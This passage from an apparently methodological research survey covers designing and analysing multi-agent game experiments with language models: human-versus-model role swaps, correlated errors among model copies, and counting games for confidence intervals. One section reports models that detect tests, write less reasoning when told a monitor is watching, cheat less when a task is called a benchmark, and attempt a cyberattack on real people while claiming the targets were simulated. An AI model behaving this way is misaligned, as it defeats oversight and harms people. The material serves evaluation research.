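People may refuse deals that agents accept, or notice a weakness that no other agent exploits. In the bargaining games in *GLEE*, people did considerably worse than models in one role and significantly better in the other, although both roles had the same information. An average over the two roles would have hidden this difference. Researchers should therefore replace one agent at a time with a person and vary which role the person plays.

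The chip-trading experiment by Qian and colleagues kept people and models separate, so it does not provide this check. However, because its rules were new, the results are less likely to be explained by memorised strategies.

Another useful check is to change the incentives for both people and agents. In an earlier human version of the pool game, groups reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%, while most of the models paid the same at both levels. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that models matched or beat the best classical strategies in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas but adapted less well than people when the setting changed.

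### Copies that think alike

Copies of one model can behave like allies because they reason in the same way. Suppose three copies, A, B and C, each name a partner, and two players share a prize if they name each other. If all three pick at random, each pair forms a quarter of the time. If they all pick the first other name on the list, A and B win every game and C is left out. If each picks the next name on the list, with C going back to A, nobody wins. Reshuffling the names before each game would reveal the first-name rule, because the excluded player would keep changing.

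*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found a related pattern, in which two copies of a model tended to do well when they needed to choose the same action but badly when they needed to choose different ones. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compares separate versions of a task in which models simply pick an answer, try to match a partner, or try to differ from one. The first version shows how often models agree without trying to coordinate.

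Copies of an agent also make the same mistakes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies judged a teammate in the card game Hanabi. Some teammates were harder to judge than others, and this was enough to make all three copies wrong together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Three matching votes from copies are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent judgements, and they do not show that the copies agreed to vote together.

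### Agents that suspect a test

A model may keep its promises because it thinks researchers are watching. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warned that models are becoming harder to oversee. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The same report describes an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Experiments that identify betrayal from agents' private plans and diaries could therefore miss some cases.

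A model can think it is being tested without changing its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but said little about how behaviour changed. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that adding a line that called the task a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

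A coalition experiment can include a warning in half its games that the model may be in a test, and a neutral line of equal length in the rest. A lower betrayal rate in the games with the warning would show that suspicion of a test affects behavior. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the model may suspect a test in both halves.

Bad behaviour can still be informative when a model suspects that it is in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which the model attempted a cyberattack on real people during a test. In reconstructions, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such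 conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Counting games

Repeated outcomes from one game can make a result look more certain than it is. In the voting experiment by Ali, 15 of GPT-4.1's 24 majority-rule offers passed, or 62.5%. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent outcomes, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

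With $n=24$, the interval for the 62.5% share runs from about 43% to 79%. The 24 offers came from 12 games, each with two versions of the final stage. If the two outcomes in each game always agreed, the second would add no information, and using $n=12$ with the same share would widen the interval to about 35% to 84%.

Since 15 is odd, at least one pair must have disagreed, so this is a slight exaggeration. If outcomes within a game have correlation $\rho$ and each game supplies $m$ of them, $n$ outcomes are worth about

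$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With only one disagreeing pair, $\rho$ is about 0.82 and the 24 offers are worth about 13.

Counting votes would make the error worse. Each offer received three votes, which are not independent because they respond to the same offer and come from copies of one model. If 45 of the 72 votes had been in favour, the share would again be 62.5%, but the interval would shrink to between 51% and 73% and seem to rule out an even split.

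The sample size is therefore the number of games, not the number of messages or votes. Researchers can still use every vote if they average the votes within each game first or calculate uncertainty by resampling whole games.
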